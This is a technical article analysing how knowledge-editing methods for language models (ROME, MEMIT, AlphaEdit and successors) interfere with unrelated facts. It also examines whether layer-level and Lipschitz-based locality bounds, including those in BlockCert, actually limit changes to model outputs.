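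In GPT-J's first layer, seven of the pairs had coefficients of 1.00 in both directions, and the next largest coefficient was 0.13. One pair matched the University of Washington with itself, because it appeared in two differently worded facts. Others included the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, the Frenchmen Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues infer that the model treats closely related knowledge alike, so that an edit to this layer changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

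Spelling is a more likely explanation. In all seven pairs, the two names end in the same letters. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP in its first layer receives only the current token. If two names share their last token, their keys in that layer are identical. The next pairs on the list also fit this explanation, since Windows 2000 overlaps with the Honda S2000, and the Honda CBX with Final Fantasy X.

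Editors normally change later layers, where the key also depends on the earlier words, so these exact collisions should be rarer there. They still show that interference can connect facts no one would think to test together, such as facts about Russian poets and motorcycles.

### Sequences and batches of edits

Extending the formula to a sequence is straightforward, because the weight changes add up. After N edits with keys k₁ to k_N, the total change at a key k is

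p(k₁, k) δ₁ + p(k₂, k) δ₂ + … + p(k_N, k) δ_N.

Each δ is the difference between the new value and what the layer returned just before that edit. If k belongs to an unrelated fact, all N terms contribute. If k is the key of an earlier edit, only the later edits disturb it, so the first edit is disturbed most and the last is exact.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose each value is a single number and someone wants to raise the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 1, one after the other. The first edit lowers the second value by 0.33, so the second edit has to add 1.33. This lowers the first value by 0.44, leaving 56% of the first edit's intended effect. Together, the edits also raise the value at the third key by 1.10, although it was meant to stay the same.

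The interference terms in the formula can cancel, either because their coefficients have opposite signs or because the δs point in different directions. The formula therefore doesn't imply Hu and colleagues' claim that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. If the terms are independent and equally likely to point either way, their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of edits, so a hundred edits produce about ten times the interference of one. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of memory network. Adding up the sizes of the interference terms there gives a bound that can exceed the signal, but for random patterns the true interference grows only as the square root of the number of patterns.

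The independence assumption can also fail. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) examined sequences of edits to models that take images as well as text, and found that later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. Interference would then grow faster than the square root of the number of edits, perhaps linearly. The actual interference can be calculated directly by computing the sum for the edits in question, which requires only the keys, the δs and C.

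MEMIT avoids some of this by making many edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stack the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the required changes into a matrix R. The update is

D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ is the average outer product of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, but ROME insists on the new value exactly, while MEMIT trades errors on the new values against changes to the old ones. A larger λ protects the old values more.

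For a single edit, this compromise does not change relative interference. The MEMIT update is the ROME update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s is kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ, so the intended change and the change at every other key shrink by the same factor and p stays the same. MEMIT has an advantage when edits are made in a batch, because it accounts for the overlaps among all the new keys together. It also recomputes the keys after editing each of its layers (six in GPT-J), because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

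MEMIT loses the advantage of batching when it makes one edit at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with single edits from a set of 2,000 CounterFact facts. The score on neighbouring facts fell continuously, although ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

Sequential editing can avoid this loss. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a one-at-a-time update that gives exactly the same weights as a single batch containing all the edits so far. It corrects repeated MEMIT by including the keys of earlier edits in the matrix that is inverted, and by accounting for the effect those edits have already had at each new edit's key. The equivalence holds for a single layer, or for several layers with separate objectives.

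If the keys and the required changes are limited in size and the keys cover every direction, the norm of the edited weights W can grow linearly with the number of edits under repeated MEMIT. Under the same conditions, it grows at most logarithmically if the method adds earlier keys to the inverse, and stays below a constant under the batch-equivalent update.

A constant limit on the size of the weight change D gives a locality bound for any number of edits, but the bound is too loose to be useful. The change at a key is at most the size of D times the size of the key. The limit on D is inversely proportional to the smallest spread of the keys in any direction, and with d dimensions that spread is at most 1/d of the squared size of the largest key. For a key as large as the largest one, the limit on the change is therefore at least d times the largest intended change. In Llama-3 8B, where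 keys have 14,336 dimensions, the bound would allow an unrelated value to move more than 14,000 times as far as any edit was meant to move its target.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not cover the rounding error that computers add, or the failed edits it causes. Because of this error, mathematically identical forms of the batch-equivalent update can give different results. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B in standard 32-bit precision, the form that recomputed the update from the original weights each time matched the batch result, with 91.3% of edits successful. A faster form that updated the inverse step by step reached only 81.2%.

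### A proposed limit of about 13 edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, tries to turn superposition into a limit on how many edits a model can take. The thesis assumes n keys of length about 1 in d dimensions, with n greater than d, and assumes that the inner product of any two is at most c/√d in size, for some constant c. Its Locality–Generalisation theorem then concerns any weight change that produces δ exactly at one key. According to the theorem, the average size of the change at the other keys is at least

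(c/√d) (1 − d/n) ‖δ‖.

This is believable for random keys. With d = 4,096, n/d = 2.1 and c = 0.80, the value in the proof, the formula gives 0.65% of the edit's change. ROME's average interference on such keys is about 0.90%, slightly less than the root-mean-square figure of 1.1%.

However, the theorem is false in general. Its assumption only limits overlaps from above, so a key can have no overlap with the others. We can extend the earlier example to three dimensions, with stored keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0)/√2 and a new one, (0, 0, 1). There are now four keys in three dimensions, and the assumption holds with c = 1.23, yet one can edit the last key without moving the others. The spanning argument doesn't apply because the other three keys lie in a plane.

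The values of s for the stored keys add up to d, so when there are more than d keys, some have s below 1, and editing those must cause interference. The proof also has a gap where it allows for a correction to the basic update. It assumes that the correction cannot affect n − d of the keys, so that each keeps as much interference as before, but a correction changes the interference at those keys too.

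The edit budget comes next. If each edit has size η and the layer can tolerate a total change of τ at a typical key, Guo allows

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − d/n))

edits. For Llama-2 7B the thesis uses τ = 0.1, d = 4,096, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and n/d = 2.1, which gives 12.8. In other words, each edit moves a typical unrelated value by 0.0078, and 13 of those make 0.1.

That calculation adds the interference linearly, as if every edit pushed a value the same way. The proof itself assumes that the edits are independent, and it correctly says that the variance of the total then grows in proportion to the number of edits. The typical total is the square root of the variance. Setting that equal to τ gives

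K = τ²d / (c²η²(1 − d/n)),

which is about 85 edits with the same inputs. Guo gets from the variance to the linear budget by citing Markov's inequality, but that inequality limits how often a quantity is large and can't show that the quantity is large.

The theorem puts a lower limit of 0.0078 on the interference from each edit. Adding these limits doesn't give a lower limit on the total interference, because the changes can cancel. So 13 is neither a proved safe number of edits nor a proved ceiling. If 0.0078 were instead a proved upper limit for each edit, the linear sum would be valid, and 12 edits would be safe however they combined.

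Guo takes d to be the width of the residual stream, but the keys that ROME edits are the wider vectors inside the MLP, which have 11,008 entries in Llama-2 7B. Setting d to 11,008 and leaving everything else unchanged gives a linear budget of 21 and a square-root budget of 230. The constant c also changes, from 0.80 in the proof to 1.10 in the budget.

Guo's experiments are the best evidence for the smaller number. The thesis reports observed capacities of 5 edits for GPT-2 Small, 6 for GPT-2 Medium, 9 for Pythia-1.4B and 13 for Llama-2 7B, all close to the predictions. Capacity grows roughly with the square root of the model's width, as the linear budget implies, rather than in proportion to width, as the square-root version implies. Real edits may therefore overlap more than independent ones would.

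The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Guo set τ at the level where Llama-2 began to lose facts measurably, and raising τ from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the budget from 6 edits to 19. The thesis's text also doesn't quite match its data. Guo writes that ROME's retention of 5,000 TriviaQA facts falls below 90% at about 15 edits, but the reported figures are 90.8% after 10 edits and 84.1% after 15, so retention drops below 90% soon after the tenth. The formula allows 38 edits for MEMIT on three layers, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

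Other experiments have made far more than 13 or 85 edits. In the original MEMIT tests, Meng and colleagues added 10,000 facts to GPT-J in one batch. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%. Liu and colleagues used their batch-equivalent update to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 72.5% after the first thousand edits and 70.5% after all 10,000.

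These results show no general ceiling at 13 or 85 edits. The number of edits a model can take before editing stops being useful depends on the update rule, how the keys overlap and what counts as damage, and a single formula in d and n leaves out most of that. The results don't show that thousands of edits are local, because accuracy scores don't count the answers that changed. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, locality was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, but the paper gives no score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the edits caused.

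### Keys that have to cover rewordings

So far the aim has been to make p small, but an edit also has to work on rewordings, for which p must be large. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive conditions for both at once, using the numerator of p, the whitened similarity β = kᵀC⁻¹kₑ.

Their argument follows the edit from the layer to the answer. A model picks the token with the highest score, so for a rewording to produce the new answer, the edit has to overturn the old answer's lead. The amount that reaches the rewording is proportional to β, so β has to be at least

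β_min = (the gap in scores to overturn) / (the most that the edit's value can shift that gap).

For an unrelated key, the edit must not overturn the lead of the correct answer. That gives an upper limit,

β_max = (the lead to preserve) / (the most that the edit's value can shift any such lead).

A rewording must reach β_min to get the new answer. Staying below β_max is sufficient to protect an unrelated key but not necessary, because the edit's value may happen not to favour a wrong answer for that key. Yan and colleagues present both limits as requirements.

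Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the size of the edit's value. A stronger edit therefore affects less similar rewordings, but it also affects more unrelated keys, and no choice of strength resolves this conflict. An editor can guarantee both properties only if even the least similar rewording is sufficiently more similar to kₑ than any unrelated key.

The derivation assumes that the edited layer affects the answer only through one later attention layer, so the thresholds are not bounds for a real model. Yan and colleagues did measure the similarities in a real model, LLaMA-2, for 100 CounterFact examples. Rephrasing the subject, such as from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

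Meanwhile some unrelated keys were very close. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the nearest keys to each subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one that ended in "The Toyota Celica". They report these similarities on a different scale from those for rewordings, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, if an edit about Jordan misses some ways of naming him and also affects Kobe Bryant, making it stronger or weaker would fix only one of those problems.

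The low similarities affected the model's answers. In the paper's tests, ROME edits succeeded on every original prompt but on only 61% of prompts with a rephrased subject. The paper's remedy is a small trained module that moves the keys of rewordings towards kₑ, with a switch that controls when it acts. The module raised success on rephrased subjects from 61% to 88% for wordings seen in training and from 63% to 76% for new ones, while locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. Because the module changes the keys non-linearly, the formula for p no longer gives the edit's full effect.

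## Do null-space edits keep their promise?

If the keys an editor wants to protect span the whole space, any change to W alters the value of at least one of them. A null-space edit is a weight change restricted to directions that the protected keys barely use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*.

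### How AlphaEdit works

1. Collect the keys to protect. Fang and colleagues take them from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts.
2. Compute the matrix C from these keys, as for ROME, and find its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the protected keys' squared components along it. A small eigenvalue means that the protected keys hardly use that direction.
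3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues near zero, and build the matrix P that projects any vector onto them.
4. Restrict the weight change to the form DP, so that P acts on a key before D does.

For a single edit that asks for a change δ at the key kₑ, the result is

DP = δ (Pkₑ)ᵀ / (r + ‖Pkₑ‖²),

where r is a constant that stops the update from becoming too large. In a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the values of earlier edits.

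If a protected key k has no component in the kept directions, then Pk = 0 and (W + DP)k = Wk. Fang and colleagues conclude that no edit, or series of edits, changes the protected values at all.

In their main experiment, they made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one on 98.9% of the edited CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9, so the edits did have side effects.

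The algebra is correct for an exact null space. Real edits fall short of that guarantee because the projection is approximate, the protected keys are only a sample, and an edit can depend on the same directions as something it should preserve.

### The projection is only approximate

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that C usually has full rank. Keys in Llama-3 8B have 14,336 entries, and 100,000 keys normally span the whole space. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so an exact version of AlphaEdit could not edit anything. In practice, the method treats every eigenvalue below a cut-off as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, but Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, report that the released code uses 0.02.

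Each edit therefore changes the protected values slightly. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage and measure it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all the protected keys.

A weaker guarantee survives. Call the cut-off ε, the kept directions u₁ to u_m and their eigenvalues μ₁ to μ_m. The eigenvectors of C diagonalise it, so the cross terms vanish and

leakage² = μ₁‖Du₁‖² + … + μ_m‖Du_m‖².

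Every μ in this sum is below ε, and the sum of the ‖Du‖² terms is the squared size of the projected update, ‖DP‖². Therefore

leakage ≤ √ε ‖DP‖.

Sugawara and Okada state a similar bound in terms of the size of the projected keys instead of the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.02, √ε is 0.14, so an update of size 1 has a leakage of at most 0.14. If C is a sum, as in the derivation, this limit covers all 100,000 keys together, and the root-mean-square change per key is at most 0.00045. If the code divides C by the number of keys before applying the cut-off, the root-mean-square change per key is at most 0.14, a bound 316 times weaker. Fang and colleagues write C as a sum and do not mention dividing, but they follow MEMIT's configuration, and MEMIT uses an average, so it is safer to assume the weaker bound.

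The formula for DP also limits the size of a single update, since ‖DP‖ is at most ‖δ‖/(2√r) for any key, or 0.16‖δ‖ at the released code's r = 10. Multiplying the two limits shows that one edit changes the protected values by a root mean square of at most 2.2% of the requested change. This is a real locality bound for the layer, but it isn't obviously better than no projection, since ROME's typical interference on random keys in 4,096 dimensions was about 1.1%.

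The bound also loosens as edits accumulate. After 45 edits of equal size, it allows a typical protected value to move as far as one edit was meant to move its target. If the changes were independent, reaching that point would take about 2,000 edits. The value for a single protected key could move much more than the average, so computing DPk directly is better for any key that matters.

ROME's update minimises the total squared change at the stored keys, so AlphaEdit's update can't achieve a smaller one on the same keys. A single MEMIT edit is ROME's update multiplied by a constant. So when C has full rank, an AlphaEdit edit causes at least as much total squared change at the stored keys as a MEMIT edit that has the same effect on the edited key's output.

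The two methods differ in how they treat the little-used directions. Least squares weights each direction by the inverse of its eigenvalue, so it uses the safest directions most. AlphaEdit treats all directions below the cut-off the same and excludes the rest.

A null-space edit can cause more total interference than ROME, as the earlier two-dimensional example with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 shows. C has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and a cut-off of 1.5 (far too high for real use) keeps only the direction (1, −1)/√2. With r set to zero, an edit to the first key leaves the third key's output unchanged but shifts the second key's output by the full amount of the edit, in the opposite direction. The total squared interference is 1, compared with 1/3 for ROME.

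Liu and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's, with or without the penalty that protects earlier edits. They present this as a violation of AlphaEdit's promise, but it is unsurprising given the least-squares argument.

Staying inside the kept directions may not protect neighbouring facts much either. After 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, Sugawara and Okada found that almost none of AlphaEdit's update lay outside those directions, while the part of MEMIT's update outside them had 26.6% of the update's total norm. Yet the two methods scored almost the same on neighbouring facts, 64.43 for AlphaEdit and 64.42 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit did succeed on more of the edits, 97.1% against MEMIT's 90.8%.

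### Thousands of edits

Much of the benefit in long runs seems to come from protecting earlier edits. Liu and colleagues compare repeated MEMIT with the "history-aware" version, which adds earlier keys to the inverse. They prove that the history-aware version has a smaller total weight change after any sequence of two or more edits.

The theorem assumes that no two edits partly undo each other, meaning that if one multiplies the matching entries of their weight changes and adds up the products, the result is never negative. The intuition behind the proof is that a history-aware update avoids directions that earlier edits used, so successive updates reinforce one another less.

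A smaller total weight change tends to mean less leakage. But the theorem only ranks two methods by this total and gives no figure for how large either total becomes, so it isn't a locality bound.

*BetaEdit*'s method restores the penalty for changing protected values, which AlphaEdit had dropped. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that the projection also avoids the keys of earlier edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the model's top answer. Liu and colleagues made the edits one at a time, and all three methods protected earlier edits.

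| Model | Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit is clearly the most durable of the three. With the same protection for earlier edits, MEMIT lasted longer than AlphaEdit on two of the models. On Llama-3 8B, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced its success to zero within 5,000 edits.

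Null-space editing still has large side effects. After 10,000 edits, accuracy on unrelated prompts had fallen by more than half, from 21.8% to 10.2% on Llama-3 8B and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3 4B.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) gives a more favourable picture of AlphaEdit at small scale. Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code and closely matched the original scores for reliability, generality and neighbouring facts after 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits in batches of 100. They count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is easier than making the new answer the model's top answer, and a model with no preference would score about 50%.

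At 5,000 edits, all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested scored between 48% and 50%. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3 8B had recovered to 69% and GPT-J to 98%, but the other two had not recovered. It is strange for a model to fail on 5,000 edits and then succeed on almost all of 10,000, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. For GPT-J, the dip looks more suspicious to me than the recovery, because Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% at 5,000 edits on a stricter test.

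The results for Llama-3 8B agree more closely. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) independently measured 67% for AlphaEdit after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, close to the 69% that Suresh and Hariharan found. The model's other abilities declined badly in the reproducibility study. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. After about 5,000 edits, the model also did much worse on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

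Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models in this study often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates text, but working around it didn't fix the problem, and they couldn't determine whether the editing or the rest of that code was responsible. The usual scores looked fine throughout because they compare probabilities and don't evaluate the generated text.

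AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2 2B, where only 45% of CounterFact edits succeeded. The suggested cause is a normalisation step that this model applies after the MLP. That could explain the failed edits, but it doesn't undermine the protection, because normalising an unchanged value gives an unchanged result.

### Merging edits from several sources

An update can also end up outside the kept directions after the projection. Sugawara and Okada consider several institutions, such as hospitals, that each edit a copy of the same model and want to combine their edits without sharing them. An existing method, CollabEdit, multiplies each institution's update by a weight matrix M and adds the results.

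For an AlphaEdit update, this turns DP into DPM, so M now acts on a protected key k before P does. Even if Pk is exactly zero, Mk may have a component in the directions that P keeps, in which case the edit changes the protected value. Sugawara and Okada call this structural leakage, and distinguish it from the leakage that the approximate projection causes in each update.

In one experiment, ten simulated institutions each made a share of 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. Each institution's update stayed within the kept directions, but the merged update had a component outside them with 14% of its total norm. Edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits, and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 64.4 to 60.2. Simple averaging avoids structural leakage because scaling an update doesn't change its direction, but it dilutes the edits, and only 31% succeeded.

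FedAlphaEdit chooses the weight matrices to match AlphaEdit's formula. The merged update then provably equals the one a single party would compute from all the edits, so only the inherited leakage remains. The proof requires each institution to compute its update once, with all keys taken from the same state of the model. Editing several layers breaks this condition because changes to lower layers alter the keys in higher ones. In the experiment with ten institutions, the success rate was 94.7%, slightly below the single-party result.

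### The protected keys are only a sample

The leakage bound covers the keys that went into C. For any other key k, the edit changes the value by the fraction

p = (kₑᵀPk) / (kₑᵀPkₑ)

of the change at kₑ. This is the interference coefficient again, with P in place of C⁻¹. A small eigenvalue shows that Wikipedia facts rarely use a direction, but the keys for computer code or a chat in Thai might use it heavily.

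*Moir* (2026) provides evidence that this matters. Training a model to follow instructions shifts its keys, and neither Wikipedia nor the original training text reproduces the shifted keys. The proposed remedy is to estimate C from text the model generates, starting from a single random token. This preserved more in the most vulnerable domains for OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The generated sample is more representative, but a proof about it still doesn't cover the inputs the sample misses.

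### Edits that need the same directions

Collecting more keys cannot solve every problem, because an edit works only through Pkₑ, the part of its key kₑ in the kept directions. If the protected keys used every direction that kₑ uses, Pkₑ would be zero and the edit would do nothing.

In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) calculate the fraction of a requested change that survives. For one edit at one layer, it is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is ‖Pkₑ‖²/r if there were no earlier edits. Among 500 sampled requests, the 95th percentile of ρ was 49 times the 5th percentile on ZsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact. For example, an edit with ρ = 4.9 would achieve 83% of the requested change, while one with ρ = 0.1 would achieve 9%. An editor could compensate by requesting a larger change, but the leakage would grow in proportion.

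Other facts about the edited subject present the same conflict. They share its key, so p is 1 and the projection does not protect them. Adding that key to the protected set would protect them but also block the edit.

Edits can also interfere with one another. In one *BetaEdit* experiment, Liu and colleagues edited the key at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the subject's key. Even with earlier edits protected, success on Llama-3 8B after 300 edits was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% with subject keys. After 2,000 edits, success was zero, compared with 95.6%. The theorem's assumption that edits don't conflict can fail here and when several edits concern the same subject.

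AlphaEdit uses the same projection as edits accumulate, even though every successful edit must have used some of the directions that the projection keeps. Lyu and colleagues measure this overlap by projecting the keys of all earlier edits and taking the norm of the result. The norm grew steadily under AlphaEdit, which they describe as drift of the null space. Some of this growth is automatic because each new key adds to the sum, and the norm doesn't measure leakage at the originally protected keys.

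Their test of old edits is more informative. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B one at a time, then rechecked the first 100. Accuracy on those edits had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit, which removes the directions of newly edited keys from the projection after each step. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, accuracy on the edited facts was 98.3% with EvoEdit and 66.8% with AlphaEdit.

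Lyu and colleagues prove that, without cut-offs, EvoEdit's projection excludes exactly the directions spanned by the original protected keys and all earlier edits. But if C has full rank, this projection leaves no directions for even the first edit. They also bound the error that cut-offs introduce when the method updates its projection. This bound accumulates over the edits up to a maximum of 1, where it rules out none of the interference that the size of the edit would allow.

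If EvoEdit starts from an approximate projection and then removes every direction an edit uses, it can protect earlier edits exactly, but each edit uses up a direction. A layer of Llama-3 8B could therefore take at most 14,336 edits, and fewer if the original cut-off had already excluded some directions.

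## Does a bound on one layer bound the model's answer?

The bounds for linear layers and null-space edits apply only to the edited layer's output. Every later block (an attention layer and an MLP, each with its own normalisation) can shrink or magnify a change, so a bound on the model's answer requires a limit on how much each block can magnify it. The block's Lipschitz constant L is such a limit, since inputs a distance r apart produce outputs at most Lr apart.

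### The composition theorem

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, combines these constants into a bound for the whole model and formalises the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Suppose the original model runs blocks B₁ to Bₙ and the edited model runs B′₁ to B′ₙ. Let εᵢ be the most by which Bᵢ and B′ᵢ can differ when given the same input, and let Lᵢ be a Lipschitz constant for B′ᵢ. An input here means the vectors at all the prompt's tokens together, because attention mixes them. The final outputs of the two models then differ by at most

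ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ.

In words, each block's error counts in full, multiplied by the constants of all the blocks after it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x and x′ be what the two models feed into block i, and let dᵢ₋₁ be the distance between them. The outputs differ by

B′ᵢ(x′) − Bᵢ(x) = [B′ᵢ(x′) − B′ᵢ(x)] + [B′ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)].

The first bracket is the difference between the same block's outputs on two inputs, so its length is at most Lᵢdᵢ₋₁. The second is the difference between two blocks' outputs on the same input, so its length is at most εᵢ. Therefore dᵢ ≤ Lᵢdᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ. Both models start from the same prompt, so d₀ = 0, and applying the inequality n times gives the formula.

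If an edit changes only one block, every other ε is zero, and the bound is that block's ε times the constants of the later blocks. Llama-3 8B has 32 blocks, so an edit to the sixth is followed by 26 more. The table shows the result if all 26 have the same constant.

| Constant per block | Magnification after 26 blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 38,000 |
| 2.0 | 67 million |

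Suppose the edited layer changes an unrelated value by 1.1% of the intended change, the typical interference calculated earlier for random keys. The bound at the end of the model is then 13% of the intended change if the constant is 1.1, and more than 400 times the intended change if it is 1.5.

Transformer blocks are unlikely to have constants of 1 or less, although these would be ideal. A block adds its result to the residual stream, so the difference between two inputs carries through to the outputs. That difference shrinks only if what the block adds cancels part of it.

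### The constants of a real model

Andric estimated constants for five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. The estimates were between 100 and 570 for attention, 1,100 and 1,900 for the MLP, and 160,000 and 600,000 for the whole block.

One experiment shows how loose the resulting bound is. To make TinyLlama refuse more harmful requests, Andric multiplied the output of the MLP in block 15 by 0.33. On 24 prompts, the model went from refusing none of the 12 harmful requests to refusing three, and it still answered the harmless ones. The edit moved the output of block 15 by up to 4.26 and the model's final hidden state by up to 42.23, so the change grew about tenfold over the six blocks after block 15, or about 1.5 times per block.

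If each of those six blocks had the smallest constant in Andric's table, the theorem would allow a change of about 7 × 10³¹. This is far looser than the limit that holds without the theorem. TinyLlama's last normalisation step scales every token's vector to a length of about 45 (before a learned rescaling), so no edit could move one by more than about 90.

Part of the problem is the multiplication, which is exact only if each block magnifies most in the direction that the previous block has just magnified. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call such products overly pessimistic. Finding the true constant is NP-hard even for plain feed-forward networks, so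 there is probably no efficient method that always works.

### What BlockCert proves and what it measures

The composition theorem is proved for any blocks, but it assumes that the given εs and Ls hold for every input the blocks could receive. Andric acknowledges not having proved this for TinyLlama.

A "certificate" in BlockCert is a record of the errors measured on a fixed set of prompts, with cryptographic fingerprints of the files so that anyone can rerun the calculation and check that the numbers match. For TinyLlama, the main set had four prompts (90 tokens) and a harder set had ten (251 tokens). The constants for the MLPs come from bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through a network, and they hold only within a distance of 1 of a chosen point. The constants for attention come from the sizes of the weight matrices, which by themselves don't give a valid constant over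 all inputs.

Even on the recorded prompts, the listed εs may be too small for the theorem, which requires the worst error. Andric lists 0.024 as the worst error of block 15 on the harder set, but elsewhere gives 0.0238 as its mean error on the same prompts.

Most of these errors are numerical differences between two implementations of the same weights, not effects of edits. In the main experiments, Andric copied each block's weights into a second implementation. With the copies in place, the residual stream moved by up to 2.13, but perplexity was practically unchanged and the next token was the same on every prompt in a small test.

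For a finite list of prompts, running both models gives the exact difference, so the theorem is unnecessary. It is useful only for inputs that nobody has run, and BlockCert does not prove a value of ε or L for those inputs.

### Why attention and normalisation are hard to bound

A linear layer has one Lipschitz constant for all inputs, the largest singular value of its matrix. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their vectors together, so the effect of a small change to one token grows with the size of the others.

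Limiting the size of the inputs fixes this. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a bound for one attention head of the kind GPT models use, in which each token sees only earlier ones. If the prompt has n tokens, each with a vector of length at most R, the constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

V is the head's value matrix, A combines its query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows with the square root of the prompt's length, so a prompt 100 times as long has a bound about ten times as large. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which the constant grows at this rate. On ordinary text, in a BERT model and a randomly initialised GPT-2, it grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the length. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because the size of the token vectors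 also changed with length.

Normalisation keeps R finite by rescaling each token's vector before it reaches attention, but it can also magnify small changes. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size S, which multiplies a small sideways change by 1/S. This shrinks the change when the vector is large, but the magnification grows without limit as the vector approaches zero. Implementations usually add a small number such as 0.00001 under the square root, which caps the factor at about 316. This cap holds for all inputs, but it is loose because real vectors are rarely anywhere near zero, and the looseness compounds because each block normalises twice.

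One could instead train a model to have small constants. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), using transformers of 145 million parameters with modified attention and no layer normalisation. A model with a bound below 10 for the whole network predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. That model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so it was operating far from the worst case the bound allows.

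### Local constants

A local Lipschitz constant measures how much a function magnifies very small changes around one input, and equals the largest singular value of the function's derivative there. Local constants are usually far smaller than global ones, but one measured at a prompt about the Space Needle does not apply to a prompt about Pike Place Market. To cover a whole region, a proof needs the largest local constant anywhere in it.

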